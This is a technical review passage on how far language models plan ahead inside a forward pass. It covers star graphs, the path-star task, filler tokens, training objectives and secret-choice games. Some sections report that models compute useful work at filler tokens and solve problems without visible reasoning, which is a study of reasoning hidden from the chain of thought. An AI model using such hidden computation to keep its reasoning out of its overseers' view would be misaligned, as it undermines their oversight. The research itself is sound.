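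The theorem about lookahead shows what a transformer can compute with the right weights, but not whether a trained language model computes it. The proof uses a network with unmasked attention, so the position for each connection can attend to connections listed later. In a causal language model, the position for "A to B" can't attend to "B to C" if that comes later in the prompt. Such a model could avoid the problem for some list orders, for instance by tracing the route backwards, but the proof doesn't cover this.

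Ma and Sojoudi also chose the weights by hand. They prove that training can produce depth-first search, but only for a two-layer network without the extra lookahead, with a fixed first layer and specially designed training examples. They expect large trained models to search more approximately.

A network also may not learn every computation it could perform. For example, it could solve the parity task in a few rounds by combining counts in pairs, but the probe results showed no sign that the models did so.

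### What models discover in training

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps language models learn to plan without writing any of them down. The tests used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, with random numbers as node names, and gives the end of one branch as the target. The model has to name the first node on the path from the center to the target.

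The first nodes of all the branches look alike, so a model can find the right one only by tracing the connections between the centre and the target. With four branches, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Branch length determines the number of planning steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis left out branches of length two, where the model can just name the node connected to the target.

The training answer contains only the first node and an end marker, which leaves no room for written steps. The experimenters could not train GPT-5.4, so they switched off its hidden reasoning instead. They trained each of the other models on a single branch length at a time, so it could not start with short branches and extend what it had learned.

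The table gives the longest branches on which each model learned to beat guessing, for at least one number of branches. The last column shows how far models trained at their limit generalized to longer branches without further training.

| Model | Learned in training | Above chance at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | at least 5 |
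| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 or 9 |

The figure for GPT-4o is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a maximum of eight steps, while its results section implies nine, four more than the five GPT-4o was trained on. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps with a few solved examples in the prompt. On six-step problems, it scored between 0.36 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, depending on the number of branches.

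The gap between the columns reflects the difference between discovering a method and carrying it out. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but after training on five-step problems, Qwen3-32B could solve some six-step and even some eight-step ones. The network therefore had enough layers for the longer problems, but training directly on them didn't provide a signal that led to the method.

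That signal is weak because a partly correct method doesn't improve the model's predictions. A model that traces four of five steps still can't identify the right first node. In the experiments, models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Then they either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at chance, and the small transformer memorised its training graphs instead.

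The small transformer still failed at four steps even with 16 or 32 layers. By contrast, Saparov and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had trained small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy and hard problems. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also taught their small transformer to write out the route and then gradually removed the written steps from its training. After that, it could plan six steps internally on graphs with two branches.

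The analysis suggests that the models trace the route backwards from the target. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the connections of the correct branch. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on branches longer than those it had trained on, it named a node further along the correct branch 95% of the time, as if it had stopped tracing backwards too early.

The exact ceiling is less certain than the gap. Qwen3-32B learned the five-step task with four or five branches, but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned it with every number of branches except four. A limit on depth alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so luck in training probably affected the results, and another run might manage more steps. Training data also varied, from 100,000 problems for the small transformer to 100 for GPT-4o. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis accept that more data might raise the ceiling, but doubt that it would be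 enough by itself.

Star graphs are also a harsher test than ordinary text, which usually has clues along the way. But the target is already in the prompt, so the models only have to work back from it. The five or eight steps are along a graph and can't be converted into a number of words.

### Lookahead in a chess network

Earlier causal evidence of lookahead in a single forward pass came from a different kind of model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer with one position for each square of the board. Leela normally combines it with an explicit search, but they ran the network alone.

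"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports activation patching experiments on chess puzzles, in which the hidden state at one square was replaced with the state from a slightly different board. Patching had an unusually large effect at the square to which the player would move after the opponent's reply, making the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy in puzzles where the network found a single best line of play.

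This is close to the test for backward planning in poems, since a representation tied to a later move influences the current one. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

The chess network had advantages that a language model lacks. Each square could attend to every other square, and the network learned from moves that an explicit search had selected, so its training data already reflected lookahead. The result shows that training can produce lookahead inside a forward pass, but the distance the chess network looks ahead is not an estimate of how far a language model looks ahead in text.

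### Filler tokens

Putting meaningless text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer gives a model more computation before it answers. Each dot is another position at which the network can process the question. The answer's position can read the results through attention, but only from lower layers, so the dots add parallel computation without lengthening the longest chain of sequential steps.

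Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common tests with and without filler tokens. Small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only after special training with reasoning that could run in parallel. The paper left open whether larger models might learn this by themselves.

Later models can benefit from filler tokens. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition math problems without writing any reasoning. Adding filler, such as a count from 1 upwards, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

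Adding filler to a prompt might change a model's answers without the model doing any useful computation at the filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models. The tasks included adding a number to a fact (such as Mozart's age at death), adding two facts, finding a letter in the name of a place or chemical element, and solving a chain of equations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

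| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number plus one fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as expected, because with causal attention those positions have no access to the question.

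Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on what the network computes at the dots. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to look up, then ran the model on one question with the cached keys and values at the dots replaced by those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The dots therefore hold information about the particular question that affects the answer, but the original question usually has enough influence to keep the other answer out of first place.

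In the equations task, DeepSeek V3 has to work out one value, multiply it, use the result to find a second value, and so on. Without filler, these intermediate values appear one after another at the answer's position, from lower to higher layers. Adding filler dots keeps that layer order but spreads the values across the dots. This fits the idea that filler gives the model more positions in which to do the same steps, rather than letting it do more steps in sequence. Brauer and colleagues base the comparison on a visual summary of one task, so it doesn't prove that the two computations are the same.

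Filler helps only some models on some tasks. Qwen3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables. On multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it from about 90% to almost zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. However, a long run of padding tokens badly reduced the accuracy of three of the four models.

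The model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing. They told it not to reason in words and gave it examples with filler. In the 71% of attempts where it complied, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. So a model can work on a later answer while it writes tokens that are easy to predict. Wu and colleagues' small models did something similar when they used padding zeros to prepare a product, but those models had been trained on that task.

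### Harder problems without written reasoning

Competition mathematics gives a broader measure of what models can do before they write their first token. In Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately and could solve about half of the problems that take a typical contestant 3.5 minutes. Across successive models, this time had been doubling every nine months.

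Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is rough. The measure also reflects abilities other than lookahead. A model that recognises a type of problem or remembers a useful formula can skip steps that a contestant must work through, so a longer human time doesn't necessarily mean a longer chain of reasoning inside the network.

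## How training objectives change the planning horizon

A network can have enough layers to look several steps ahead and still not learn to do so. The star graphs on which GPT-4o learned to trace five connections go back to *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which designed them to test whether next-token training is itself an obstacle to learning to look ahead. In that paper's version, the path-star task, the model has to write the whole path from the centre to the goal.

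### The path-star task

In one example, a graph has three arms that start at node 12: 12–40–7–31, 12–5–88–23 and 12–61–19–56. The prompt lists the nine connections in random order and gives 12 as the start and 23 as the goal, so the correct answer is 12, 5, 88, 23. Under teacher forcing, the network always reads the correct preceding nodes.

| Answer so far | Next node | How the network can find it |
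|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | Trace back from 23 to 88, then to 5 |
| 12, 5 | 88 | Look up the connection that starts at 5 |
| 12, 5, 88 | 23 | Look up the connection that starts at 88 |

Only the first choice needs lookahead, because the network can find each later node with a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan call these lookups a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The network learns the lookups quickly because they are simple. The later nodes then cause almost no loss, so the network learns nothing more about the path from them and has to learn the backward search from the loss on the first node alone. As in the previous section's star graphs, a partly correct search is no better than guessing. If there were ten candidate operations for each of three backward steps, only one of the 1,000 combinations would improve the prediction.

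Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a 12-layer transformer, the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs of each shape. On new graphs of the same shape, none did better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large. The number of nodes per arm includes the centre.

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path hidden | Path reversed |
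|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To confirm that the models relied on lookups, the experimenters wrote a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

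In the hidden-path version, identical dummy tokens replace the answer's nodes in the input, but the true nodes remain the training targets, so the network can no longer find each node by looking it up from the previous one. The easiest node to predict is now the one just before the goal, which is one step back from information in the prompt. Once the network can find that node, the one before it is only one step further. Accuracy rose first for the later nodes, as this would predict. A network that succeeds this way has probably worked out the whole path before it outputs the first node. This training is also harder to get started, and the small transformer learned only the easiest graph, while Mamba learned none.

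When a network writes the answer in reverse, it can look up each node, because only one path leads back from the goal. Networks score almost perfectly on this version, which shows that they can perform each backward step when they write the steps out.

In another control, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, and it still did no better than guessing. The lookups therefore do harm by using up the supervision that would have made the first step learnable, not by interfering with a step the model could have learned on its own.

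### Is next-token prediction at fault?

A perfect next-token predictor would choose the right arm every time, by the chain rule, so the dispute is about whether models can learn to do this. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with six-layer transformers, two million training graphs, and eleven training runs per setting. When the connections were shuffled, every run of the ordinary causal model failed, although Frydenlund also proved that some causal transformer can solve the task.

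When each arm's connections were kept in order and the question came before the graph, every run still using teacher forcing succeeded. This is weak evidence of learned planning, because the model can then find the first node by looking a fixed number of places before the goal in the list.

An encoder-decoder model gives a better counterexample. It reads the prompt with attention in both directions and then writes the answer from left to right. At first it failed on shuffled connections too. Each graph in the original data came with only one goal, which let models memorise accidental patterns, so Frydenlund added more questions about the same graphs. The encoder-decoder then learned the task in one of eleven runs with two arms, in up to five of eleven with three, and in none with five. Even one success shows that teacher forcing does not rule out the solution.

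Thankaraj and colleagues got much more reliable results by changing the training text. In some examples, they copied a later stretch of the path and inserted it between special markers before the arm's first node. They kept the network and the next-token loss the same, except that they didn't train the model to predict the opening marker. On arms of five nodes, the model then wrote correct paths 100% of the time without the inserted stretch. Ordinary training had reached 20% with five arms and 5% with twenty. The copied nodes probably helped because some are only a step or two from the goal, so they are easier for the network to learn to predict on the way to the first node. With two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at about 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote a later stretch itself.

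The models in the previous section that learned to trace several connections from the first node alone support the same conclusion. The failure therefore lies in what a particular network can learn from this supervision, not in next-token prediction as such. Bachmann and Nagarajan's original claim was about training, so the replies narrow it more than they refute it. It is unclear how much the failure matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that a model trained on stories learns to explain a double agent's betrayal after the fact but not to set it up in advance. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends beyond tasks in which a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled connections.

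### Writing in other orders

Frydenlund also tested models that do not have to write from left to right. One lets every position attend to every other and learns by filling in randomly masked nodes of the answer, much as some diffusion language models do. With extra questions per graph and more layers, it learned the shuffled task in every run on graphs with two, three or five arms and in 91% of runs with four, whereas the causal model never learned it.

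The freedom to fill in the path in any order does not seem to explain the model's success. The model could have filled in the goal first and worked backwards by lookup, but it was just as accurate when it filled in the whole path in a single step. A second model had the same training but processed the prompt separately from the answer, and its larger version failed in every run. The first model may have succeeded because the prompt's positions could attend to the answer's positions, which gave the network more room to work out the path internally. Frydenlund suggests an explanation of this kind but has not tested it.

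### Predicting several tokens at once

Hiding the path forces the network to predict many tokens from the prompt alone. Multi-token prediction is a milder version for ordinary text. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues introduced it for today's usual type of language model in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Most of the layers form a shared trunk. Several output heads read the trunk's hidden state at each position, one for the next token, one for the token after that, and so on. The loss adds up their errors:

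$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_i(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $p_i$ is the output of the head for distance $i$, and $k$ is the training horizon. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. Developers can discard the extra heads after training and generate text in the usual way.

In ordinary training, the error in predicting a token four positions ahead reaches the current hidden state only if a later position attends to that state. The fourth head predicts that token from the current hidden state, so its error reaches the state directly. The head also has no access to the three tokens in between, so the model can't use them to look up the token instead of planning ahead. In the example graph, the second head at node 12 has to predict 88 before 5 appears in the answer.

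Each of these separate heads predicts its token without access to the tokens the others choose. In the bookkeeper example, the most likely token should be "an" for the first head, at 0.65, and "bookkeeper" for the second, at 0.35, which together make "an bookkeeper". DeepSeek-V3 instead uses a chain of modules, in which each prediction can depend on the tokens before it, but it was trained to predict only one extra token. Both designs also require the network to use part of its hidden state for tokens that may be impossible to predict. According to *LightMTP*, Gloeckle and colleagues found that their method hurt models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters.

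### Predicting hidden states instead

Newer methods train the network to predict its own later hidden states. In Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small extra network $g$ receives the present final-layer state and the true next token and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{h}_{t+2} = g(\hat{h}_{t+1}, x_{t+2}), \ \dots$$

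The loss adds two penalties to the ordinary next-token loss, one for the distance between the predicted and actual states and one for differences between the token probabilities those states produce. Training treats the actual states as fixed targets, so the network can't lower the loss by making them easier to predict.

Although $g$ receives the true next token, it has no direct access to the prompt, so it can't predict what follows 5 unless $h_t$ at node 12 already contains that information. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the text so far that matters for predicting the rest. In the proof, $h_t$ gives the next token's probabilities, $g$ then gives the next state, and these steps repeat to the end of the text. Ordinary training does not require $h_t$ to contain all of this, because later positions can retrieve what they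 need from the cache.

Such a state need not be a plan, because a vector that stored the whole text so far would also satisfy the theorem without representing any later word. The evidence for lookahead therefore has to come from experiments. On path-star graphs with up to seven arms of seven nodes, models trained this way stayed close to 100% correct, while models trained with the multi-token method did not.

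*LightMTP* (October 2026) does not give its extra network the true next token. The network reads one final-layer state and predicts the direction of the states up to $k$ tokens later, at a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. It adds at most 1% to the number of parameters.

### Gains and losses

Both papers tested planning with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50, it can reach 24 by writing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. If it starts with 90 + 8 = 98, the sum is correct, but no continuation that uses every number once reaches 24. Looking ahead therefore helps the model choose its first equation.

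Teoh and colleagues report the following percentages of solved puzzles. Ordinary next-token training solved 33.1%.

| Training | Horizon 1 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

The advantage of predicting hidden states is large at the shortest horizon and nearly gone at the longest. *LightMTP* found something similar with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. In the next table, the Countdown score is each method's best over several horizons, while the general score is an average over 22 tests at one setting. A method's two scores therefore do not always come from the same model.

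| Training | Countdown | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 46.4 | 40.4 |
| Separate heads with an extra layer each | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| Separate linear heads | 58.9 | 39.9 |
| Chained modules, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 55.4 | 35.8 |
| LightMTP, one later state | 56.7 | 40.1 |

After each equation, the experimenters also checked whether the target was still reachable. Models trained with the separate heads, the chained modules or LightMTP kept it reachable more often than the next-token model did. This is better evidence of planning than the final score, because it separates choosing a useful equation from calculating it correctly.

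Outside such puzzles the benefits are small, and some methods make models worse. The models with separate heads or chained modules did worse on the general tests despite training on 12 to 21% more text. On grade-school maths problems, LightMTP's best variant raised the share of problems where the right number appeared in at least one of five attempts from 42.0% to 43.8%, which is within the variation between runs. Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their method raised average accuracy on eight tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 10.5 to 10.9.

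A model is not necessarily better when its hidden states contain more information about later tokens. A LightMTP variant that penalises states for being too similar across positions made later tokens easier to read with a probe but made general performance slightly worse. In small models trained on children's stories, however, Teoh and colleagues' method improved probe predictions up to 20 tokens ahead without hurting next-token prediction. Earlier, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had found that the amount of shared information did not differ consistently between next-token and multi-token training.

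Some of the reported gains from these objectives are in speed. Teoh and colleagues generated text up to 3.3 times as fast by letting their small network draft tokens for speculative decoding, though this did not make the text better planned. *SEED* (Lin, Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) reports an average speed-up of 2.7 times from drafting with only a model's last few layers, which reuse results cached during the previous check.

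Noci and colleagues' latent lookahead training changes generation as well as the loss. The network feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were another token, and repeats this several times before it writes anything. Training compares the predictions at these unwritten positions with the true upcoming tokens. The positions can also attend to one another in both directions, so a prediction for the third blank of a Sudoku can correct the prediction for the first.

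Noci and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch. For comparison, they gave another model the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ProsQA, a task in which the model must identify which of two nodes a given node connects to.

| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 78.0 | 12.5 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
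| Pause tokens | 86.0 | 12.5 | 82.5 | 19.5 |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5 | 35.5 | 91.8 | 21.5 |

Extra layers did not produce the same gain; an ordinary 32-layer model solved 80.0% of the small Sudokus. Repeated passes helped even without targets for the intermediate positions, so part of the improvement comes from computation and part from the lookahead targets. The maze improvement is about six more mazes solved out of 200. When the researchers added the method to two pretrained language models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, results on maths and logic were mixed and, overall, about equal to those from ordinary training. So far, the large gains come from small models trained on a single kind of puzzle.

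### Rewards on whole responses

The objectives above all imitate existing text. Reward training scores text that the model has written itself. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program or another model assigns the whole response a reward $R(x, y)$, and training makes responses with high rewards more probable. In its simplest form, training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[(R(x,y) - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big]$$

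where $\pi$ is the model and $b$ is the average reward. Every token of a response gets the same weight, $R - b$, so a reward earned at the end reaches the first token directly.

Suppose that "an archivist" earns a reward of 1 in the earlier example and the other phrases earn nothing. The average reward is 0.20, and each response is weighted by its reward minus that average. Each "an archivist" therefore raises the probability of "an" with a weight of 0.80, while each "an accountant" or "an auditor" lowers it with a weight of 0.20. The average weight is about +0.11 for responses that begin with "an", compared with −0.20 for those that begin with "a". Training therefore makes "an" more likely because of a noun that comes after it, even though 69% of the responses that began with "an" earned nothing. Long responses require many samples for this averaging because a single reward applies to hundreds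 of choices.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. They then maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_0$. The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. This is one of Blondel and colleagues' energy-based models, with the score $\log \pi_0 + R/\beta$. Summing over all continuations gives the probability of a single token $v$ after the text $s$:

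$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_0(v \mid s)\,\frac{M(s \oplus v)}{M(s)}, \qquad M(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s\big]$$

The original probability rises if this exponential average of the reward is higher for responses that continue from $v$ than for those that continue from $s$ in general.

If $\beta$ is 1 and "an archivist" gets a reward of log 4, its probability quadruples before rescaling. The four phrases then have weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.80, which sum to 1.60. After rescaling, the probability of "an" rises from 0.65 to 0.78, and that of "archivist" after "an" rises from 0.31 to 0.64. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 2$, "an" would reach only 0.71. If $\beta$ is 1 and "a bookkeeper" gets the reward instead, "a" rises from 0.35 to 0.68. "Bookkeeper" was already certain after "a", so rewarding the noun changes only the probability of the article.

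The formula only reweights responses the original model could already write. A response with zero probability stays at zero, and training will rarely sample one whose probability is close to zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan write that it is unclear how a model that almost never produces the right plan could discover it from feedback. The path-star task poses a different difficulty. With two arms, a model that guesses picks the right one half the time, so it is rewarded often. But it already completes any arm correctly, so the reward depends only on whether the first node was right. GPT-2 Large failed to learn from that same signal.

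### Does post-training increase planning?

As with next-token training, a network could reach the optimal probabilities by representing "archivist" early or only by learning to write "an" more often. Better answers don't show which it does either, since Karan and Du raised accuracy by changing only the sampling.

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on human feedback follow a kind of blueprint. These models had become worse at predicting arbitrary documents. Their different answers to the same prompt also tend to share certain phrases, which could serve as fixed points for the rest of the text. But shared phrases would also appear if training had only made each choice of token less random, without the model representing any phrase before reaching it.

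To test whether post-training changes how a model plans, researchers need to apply the same intervention before and after it. Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiments come closest to this. Steering worked much less well in two small untuned models than in their tuned versions. This suggests that post-training makes small models rely more on a planned rhyme, but it doesn't show that the reward is responsible, because tuning usually also trains models to imitate example answers. Untuned models may also be worse at following the request for a couplet.

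The parity results of Xu, Yu and colleagues show that reward alone does not always lengthen a model's planning horizon. Their specialist model had been trained on this task with reinforcement learning, but the probe still predicted the answer no better than chance with one digit left to count. The model could earn its reward by counting in writing, so it didn't need to compute the answer earlier.

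## How written text extends the planning horizon

A model that counts in writing doesn't have to work out the count in advance, because every later forward pass can use what it has written. A written result enters the next pass at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for the next step. The number of layers limits the sequential work in one pass, but a model can spread a long calculation over as many passes as the text has tokens.

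### Counting in writing

Suppose a prompt asks whether the digit 7 occurs an odd or even number of times in the list 7 3 7 7 1 7 2 7. To answer at once, the network has to combine all eight digits in a single pass. If the model instead writes "odd" or "even" after each digit, every step needs only the previous word and one new digit. With $s_t$ equal to 1 when the count up to digit $x_t$ is odd and 0 when it is even,

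$$s_t = s_{t-1} + [x_t = 7] \pmod 2$$

where the bracket is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise.

| Digit | Previous written word | New written word |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | – | odd |
| 3 | odd | odd |
| 7 | odd | even |
| 7 | even | odd |
| 1 | odd | odd |
| 7 | odd | even |
| 2 | even | even |
| 7 | even | odd |

At the last digit, the network can use the word "even" that it has already written instead of repeating the calculation over the first seven digits. The step would be the same after 700 digits, except that the network would have to find its place in a longer list. This fits the Tele-Lens result, in which the answer became readable only after the last digit.

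*Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a task where models see one letter per turn and then say which of two letters occurred more often. When the models could reason before answering, they went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, then attended to those counts when they answered. They answered more accurately and weighted early and late letters more equally. Longer lists took more reasoning tokens.

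If a model has written an outline that lists costs, then risks, then a recommendation, it can refer back to the outline when it finishes the section on costs. Its hidden states don't have to represent the next topic throughout that section. Writing the outline still requires some lookahead, because the model has to put the topics in a sensible order.

### What one drawn word settles

A written word also rules out continuations. In the bookkeeper example, before the software draws the article, there are 1.96 bits of uncertainty about which of the four phrases it will write. If it draws "a", only "bookkeeper" can follow, so no uncertainty remains. If it draws "an", three nouns are still possible and 1.58 bits remain. The average is 1.02 bits, so drawing the article removes almost half the uncertainty.

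The random draw decides which article appears, so text can become much more predictable from one token to the next even if no earlier hidden state represented the outcome.

### False first steps

Yan and colleagues argue that a model's own text can change its plan as well as narrow it. They treat the plan as an inference about the whole response $s$ from the prompt $I$:

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\, P(s)$$

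Here $P(s)$ is the model's general expectation about responses to this kind of task, and $P(I \mid s)$ measures how well the prompt fits a particular response. They argue that because human prompts differ from the text a model produces, many responses seem to fit at first and the general expectation dominates. As the model's own text accumulates, fewer responses fit, and the plan shifts towards what the prompt asked for. Early hidden states would then predict later tokens poorly even if the model followed its current plan at every step.

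If this is right, hidden states should predict upcoming text better as a response gets longer. To test this, Yan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each write 69 lists of 60 guesses of people's heights, using greedy decoding and a different starting height for each list. They then used linear regressions to predict later guesses from the hidden states. The share of variance explained fell steeply the further ahead the guess was. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three guesses, it rose as the list grew, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen.

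Greedy decoding often produces loops, which could cause the same rise because a repeating list is easy to predict from its latest entries. Yan and colleagues also fit each regression at a fixed position on only 69 examples, although each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and they describe no test on new lists. They did not compare the models' lists with equally long lists from another source, so the rise may come from having more text of any kind.

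Their other experiment does compare sources. They drew 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked Llama to continue the list with 64 more. In a new run, they showed Llama only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue those. They used seven means for the distribution and repeated each condition 100 times. The table gives the average of the first number Llama wrote.

| True mean | After numbers from the distribution | After its own numbers |
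|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.70 | 49.24 |
| 30 | 29.41 | 33.68 |
| 10 | −1.91 | 9.39 |
| 0 | −9.63 | −2.71 |
| −10 | −14.53 | −14.28 |
| −30 | −31.84 | −34.29 |
| −50 | −47.67 | −49.84 |

Given numbers from the distribution, both models tended to start too low and then correct themselves, sometimes overshooting before they settled near the true mean. This supports the idea of a false first step, but the evidence that a model's own text prevents it is weaker. Five of Llama's seven differences between the columns are statistically significant, but in two of those five (at 30 and −30) the first number moved further from the true mean. None of Qwen's differences is significant. Yan and colleagues also caution that they did not test free text, so the results may not apply to ordinary writing.

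### Secret numbers and hidden words

In this Bayesian account, a plan can be a probability distribution over many responses. Researchers use games with a secret to test whether a model can settle on one answer without writing it down.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only with "DONE". The text determines the cache, so the hidden states after "DONE" are the same in every run and can't hold a different choice each time. Each model's later answers were spread over all ten options, so it hadn't settled on the same option every time either.

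When the prompt stated a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. When the software drew an option and added it to the text, the models kept to it in about 99% of continuations. The models could therefore keep to a choice, but the choice didn't exist until it was written.

In twenty questions, a player who hasn't chosen an answer can easily be mistaken for one who has. Suppose the possible answers are "cat", "dog", "eagle" and "salmon". Asked whether the answer is a mammal, a player who has chosen the cat will say yes, but a player who has chosen nothing can also say yes, narrow the options to the cat and the dog, and decide between them at the end. Both players can give the same answers throughout. In the *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) version, a model loses as soon as it contradicts itself, so a model without a fixed choice could still win.

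If a model contradicts itself about an object it was asked to think of, that doesn't prove it never chose one. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others by size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, which they attribute mainly to the model not having stored an object. But when they named the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings, it still failed in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures therefore need another explanation, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

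Their number game is more informative. They asked 17 models, none newer than April 2025, to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had fixed its choice, its probabilities of answering "yes" should add up to 1 across the ten numbers. For eleven models the sum was 0.05 or less, so they almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about.

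A sum of 1 would not prove a fixed choice, because a model that picked a number only when asked could also produce that sum. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but it said yes to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The text before the question was the same each time, so a model with a fixed choice would have said yes to the same number in every run and never to any other.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models hosting a game of hangman kept to one secret word. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that still fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open models passed in 2 to 12% of games when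 they saw only the public conversation, and in 82 to 98% when they could also read their earlier private reasoning. With short private notes that they rewrote every turn, they passed in 76 to 100%.

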